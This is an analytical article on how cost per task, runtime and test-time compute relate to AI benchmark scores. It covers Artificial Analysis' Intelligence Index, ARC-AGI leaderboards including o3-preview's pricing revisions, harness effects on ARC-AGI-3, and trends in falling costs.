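Anthropic's Fable models also came to cost more per task despite a price cut. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reported that the price fell from $10 to $8 per million input tokens and from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. In tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), the cost per task at maximum effort rose from $13.04 for Fable 5.1 to $26.54 for Fable 5.2. If the mix of tokens stayed the same, Fable 5.2 used about 2.5 times as many tokens per task. A small revision of the benchmarks between the two tests may explain some of the increase.

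The software around a model, often called a harness, also affects the cost, because it determines what the model has to reread at each step. Fable 5.2's 275 million output tokens cost $11,000 at the listed price. Its 28.3 billion input tokens would cost $226,000 at the full price but only about $4,500 with the 98% discount for cached text. The actual input cost is between these two figures, because the model has to read text once before it can be cached. A harness that keeps rewriting earlier text could lose most of the discount.

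All of these costs are for Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. Its cost per task is averaged across the benchmarks with the same weights as the score, so one expensive benchmark can dominate the average. If a benchmark with 15% of the weight cost $60 per task and the other eight cost only a few cents, the average would be just over $9.

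### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier contains the systems that no other system beats on both score and cost. A model is off the frontier if a buyer could get a higher score for the same money, or the same score for less. The leading models' figures on the Intelligence Index for late October and November 2026 were:

| Tested | Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| October | Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 35 | $0.98 |
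| October | GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | 55 | $1.27 |
| October | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 57 | $6.24 |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 58 | $10.04 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | about $0.94 |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | about $4 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 65 | $26.54 |

The figure for GPT-6.2 Sol comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), which puts that model's cost at about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's. The $4 figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

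In October, raising Opus 5.5 from low to maximum effort added 23 points for ten times the cost. Moving along the frontier from GPT-6.1 Sol to Opus 5.5 at maximum effort added only about 3 points for eight times the cost. The slope between two models on the frontier is therefore a poor measure of how much either gains from extra inference.

In October, Fable 5.1 was the most expensive of the ten highest-scoring models but scored below the cheaper Opus 5.5, so it was off the frontier. Fable returned to the frontier two weeks later with Fable 5.2, which had the highest score of any model. Fable 5.2 scored 3 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra and cost more than six times as much per task. Differences of about one point are less reliable. Opus 5.5's score rose from 58 to 59 between the two articles, and Artificial Analysis also revised the index in that period.

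### Why a price is not a measure of compute

A price depends on the chips, how many users share them, any discounts, and the seller's profit margin or loss, which outsiders can't see. If a developer cuts a model's price, the model moves left on the chart even though it uses just as much compute per task.

GPT-6.2 Astra shows how hard it is to infer compute from cost. Its cost per task was about 36% lower than its predecessor's, but OpenAI had also cut the ordinary token price by 20% and the price of cached input by 60%, from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens. The new model could have used fewer tokens, the same number or more, depending on how much of the input came from the cache.

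Anthropic's fast mode raises the cost per task without changing the model. According to Franzen, it generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price, so the same answer would appear on the chart at twice the cost.

The choice of axis also affects which models look efficient. In November, Artificial Analysis found that most models on the cost frontier were OpenAI's, and the rest were Anthropic's and Meta's. When it plotted score against output tokens, Fable 5.2 was the only model on the frontier that wasn't OpenAI's. At least one Meta model therefore reached the cost frontier without using unusually few tokens, probably because its tokens were cheap.

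One advantage of cost over a token count is that it partly accounts for the extra compute larger models use per token, since they usually have higher prices.

### o3-preview's two results

ARC Prize's first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, consists of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize tested o1-preview in September 2024, and its report, *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), argued that a single score is no longer an objective measure once test-time compute can vary. On the public puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21%, but o1-preview averaged 4.2 minutes per puzzle and Claude 0.3.

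Three months later, ARC Prize tested o3-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o3, with two different numbers of samples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results:

| Puzzles | Samples per puzzle | Score | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
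| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

ARC Prize reported that the larger runs used roughly 172 times as much compute. On the semi-private puzzles, this almost exactly matches the increase from 6 samples to 1,024, and samples averaged about 56,000 tokens in both runs. The extra compute therefore went into more samples of the same length, which added 11.8 points, or about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. On the public puzzles, the number of tokens rose only 86-fold, so the 172-fold figure does not fit both sets.

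The dollar figures are much less certain than the token counts, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. ARC Prize had to use a price from another model and has since changed its choice twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original cost of the six-sample run on the public puzzles as $6,677, which implies a price of $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model at the time. In December 2025, it switched to the price of o3-pro. Multiplying each price by the semi-private token counts gives:

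| Date of estimate | Price per million tokens | Cost per puzzle, 6 samples | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |

Press reports from early 2025 give similar numbers. Data Phoenix put the smaller run at around $200 per puzzle. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the estimate for the larger run had risen from about $3,000 to about $30,000. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop defended the o1-pro price as a closer match because of the amount of test-time compute involved. The estimate later fell almost tenfold, although the runs had not changed.

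ARC Prize's current table still mixes two of these prices. It lists $66,772, the o1-pro figure, for the six-sample run on the public puzzles. At $80 per million tokens, that run would cost $8,880, or $22 per puzzle instead of the listed $167.

The choice of price also affects whether the main result met ARC Prize's $10,000 limit for its public leaderboard. The six-sample run on the semi-private puzzles cost about $2,000 at the original price but would have cost $20,100 at the o1-pro price. At the latest price, the larger run cost $453,000 more than the smaller one and solved about 12 more puzzles. That is roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle, compared with the $5 or so per puzzle that ARC Prize had paid people.

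### The o3 that OpenAI released

In April 2025, OpenAI released o3, a different model from o3-preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) found that o3 scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort and 53% at medium, far below o3-preview's 75.7%. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of similar puzzles, o3 scored 1.9% for $1.22 per task at low effort and 2.9% for $2.52 at medium.

OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released model had less test-time compute available than o3-preview. It had also fine-tuned the released model for chat and other products, and had trained only o3-preview directly on ARC-AGI puzzles. The drop from 75.7% to 53% therefore does not isolate the effect of test-time compute.

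At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would lower its score to about 30%. ARC Prize published neither figure on its leaderboard, since the puzzles o3 answered first tended to be easier. On puzzles that o3 solved at both medium and high effort, it consistently used more tokens at high effort to reach the same answer.

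In a later comparison by ARC Prize, o3 at high effort scored 6.5% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.83 per task. That is a third of April's medium-effort cost, even though higher effort normally uses more tokens, which suggests a large price cut. o3-pro scored 4.9% for $7.55 per task, well off the frontier.

### The ARC Prize leaderboards in late 2026

When the best models have nearly the same score, a chart of score against cost per task mostly ranks them by cost. This was true of ARC-AGI-1 by November 2026. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries from June to November with exactly 98.5%. The top two scores on ARC-AGI-2 were also close, with GPT-6.2 at 95.8% and GPT-6 at 95.0%.

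Costs by effort setting are available for a slightly older model, Claude Opus 4.8, in ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.2% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.7% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.1% | $2.74 |
| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | did not finish | |

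Most of the gain came between low and medium effort. On ARC-AGI-1, going from high to max effort more than doubled the cost and raised the score by half a point. On ARC-AGI-2, timeouts occurred at max effort, so the chart has no data point for the setting that would have used the most compute.

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with interactive games without instructions. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how few actions it takes. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 reached almost 100%, and by late November Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.7%.

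The software around the model made an enormous difference. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second harness, the provider adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost of the semi-private test under each:

| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost |
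|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra-high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the provider adapter, every increase in effort made the test cheaper. With the standard harness, the trend was less regular, but maximum effort was still the cheapest setting. A plausible reason is that each action requires another call to the model, and more reasoning at the start reduces the number of actions needed to work out the game. Higher effort settings therefore don't always use more inference compute. On this benchmark, a chart of score against effort would slope in the opposite direction from a chart of score against cost.

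The provider adapter also used 49% fewer tokens than the standard harness when both solved the game. OpenAI had pushed for such a change in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6's score. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% in November also depended on the provider adapter. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, since the standard one tests all developers' models the same way and the adapter shows what a model can do with its developer's tools.

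According to its notes, the ARC-AGI-3 chart includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. If ARC Prize applies that limit strictly, the chart would omit every GPT-6 Astra run in the table. A community harness called Tycho cost much less, scoring 100% on the easier public demonstration games for $2,986, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

ARC Prize also compares these costs with what it paid human players, about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. Electricity equal to the energy a player's brain used would cost less than a tenth of a cent. The payment mostly covers the player's time, so price and computation are very different quantities even for people.

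Small systems built for ARC Prize's annual contest have improved quickly too. The 2025 winner scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per task, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Faisal reported that the 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% with a system that runs offline, and that three other teams passed 85%.

### Runtime as the horizontal axis

Some charts use runtime instead of cost. Epoch AI measured how long models took to run several benchmarks, with data up to May 2025. Among the models with the best accuracy for their runtime, halving the error rate typically meant taking 2 to 6 times as long, depending on the task.

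The range matters a lot for a user deciding whether to wait. A tenfold increase in runtime would lower a 20% error rate to about 2% if each halving of the error rate doubles the runtime, but only to about 8% if each halving takes six times as long. GPQA Diamond is near the slow end. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84% there and took 54 times as long as GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 28%, so runtime increased about sixfold per halving.

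This comparison is between models, and a single model can gain much less from extra inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 66% on GPQA Diamond with thinking off. With a limit of 16,000 thinking tokens, it scored 77% and took nearly nine times as long. Raising the limit to 64,000 tokens added another 45% to the runtime and left the score at 77%.

Runtime is also an unreliable guide to compute. In Epoch's data, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 took about half as long as the 405-billion-parameter version on GPQA Diamond, but eight times as long on the hardest level of MATH. The smaller model needs only about a sixth of the compute per token, so the slow MATH run was probably due to how the hosting company served the model.

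### How the frontier moves

The frontier moves up when a new model reaches a higher score and left when an existing score becomes cheaper. In April 2025, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million, according to Epoch AI. The token count fell almost ninefold, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost nearly three times as much.

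A threefold drop in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold drop per year. Epoch very roughly estimates that, overall, the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Epoch attributes this to smaller models that match older large ones, more concise reasoning, more efficient software and cheaper chips. If a task costs $50,000 when an AI first manages it, two years later it would cost $500 at a tenfold annual decline, or $2,000 at a fivefold one.

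Other comparisons give much larger drops:

| Score held constant | Period | Fall in cost |
|---|---|---|
| About 27% on FrontierMath | 8 months | 3 times |
| o3-preview's larger result on ARC-AGI-1 | about 1 year | about 390 times |
| 57 on the Intelligence Index | 2.5 months | about 7 times |

The 390-fold drop in cost compares o3-preview, run with 1,024 samples per puzzle, to GPT-5.2, which did about as well a year later for around $12 per task. Most of the drop came from using far fewer parallel samples. The larger o3-preview run used 172 times the compute of the smaller one to gain 12 more points, which made it an extremely expensive starting point.

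The later Opus 4.8 shows how much the measured fall in cost depends on the starting point. At low effort, it scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly above o3-preview's best semi-private score, for $0.67 per task. That is about 6,800 times cheaper than o3-preview's larger run, but only 40 times cheaper than its smaller one. If the larger run is priced at the o1-pro rate that ARC Prize used for most of 2025, the ratio rises from 6,800 to about 51,000. None of these ratios measures a steady yearly trend.

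On the Intelligence Index, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score in November at 15% of the cost, about 11 weeks after ARC Prize listed GPT-6. At that rate, the cost would fall by a factor of about 9,000 in a year. But most of the saving was available before GPT-6.2 came out, because OpenAI was already selling GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored only 2 points lower, for $1.27 per task.

Estimates also differ because some track the price of a token and others the cost of a finished task. Epoch AI considers its own earlier study of price trends poor evidence here because that study left out reasoning models and tasks that benefit from longer answers. The cost per task can rise even as token prices fall if models write enough additional tokens. Epoch's estimated decline of 5 to 10 times a year is the most useful of these rates for planning, although it too is a rough judgement. Epoch warns that the decline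 could slow if very small models cannot become good general agents.

The cost of reaching a given score falls over time, but the cost of reaching the highest score can rise. At maximum effort, Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though the price of reading cached text had fallen by 75%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index but costs 20% more* (2026). Fable 5.2 then cost twice as much as Fable 5.1. Both trends are relevant to Ord's argument that reinforcement learning leaves users with lasting inference costs, since users who need a fixed level of performance pay less each year, while those who always want the best model may keep paying more.

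### What the charts leave out

A developer can spread the cost of training over every task the model's users run. Training that costs $1 billion adds 10 cents per task if the model completes 10 billion tasks, and $100 per task if it completes 10 million. The price of a commercial model may cover some of this cost, but buyers can't tell how much. When other companies host an open model, their prices may cover none of the developer's training costs. Two models at the same point on a chart can therefore differ greatly in training compute and total spending.

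Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* is unusual because its reported cost includes training. Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it scored 44% on the public puzzles. The network learned from the training puzzles and from the examples in the puzzles it had to solve, with the test answers hidden. The total cost of 67 cents comes to less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 public puzzles. Most points on a cost chart leave out training, so comparing them with this result understates its advantage. However, Vakde's network can only solve this kind of puzzle, while a general-purpose model can do many other tasks once trained.

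Tuning a model to a benchmark can also make the model look cheap. OpenAI trained o3-preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles, and in December 2024 ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it could not say how much the training had contributed to the score. The leading systems in the 2025 contest relied on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles, but the winner's $0.20 per task covers only the compute used during the test. Epoch AI adds that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks, which could make costs in ordinary use appear to fall faster than they do.

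Keeping the questions or answers secret removes part of this problem by preventing developers from training on the exact answers. According to Artificial Analysis, private test sets or held-out answers now make up 60% of the Intelligence Index. Developers can still train on thousands of similar tasks, however, and the chart will not include the cost of that training.
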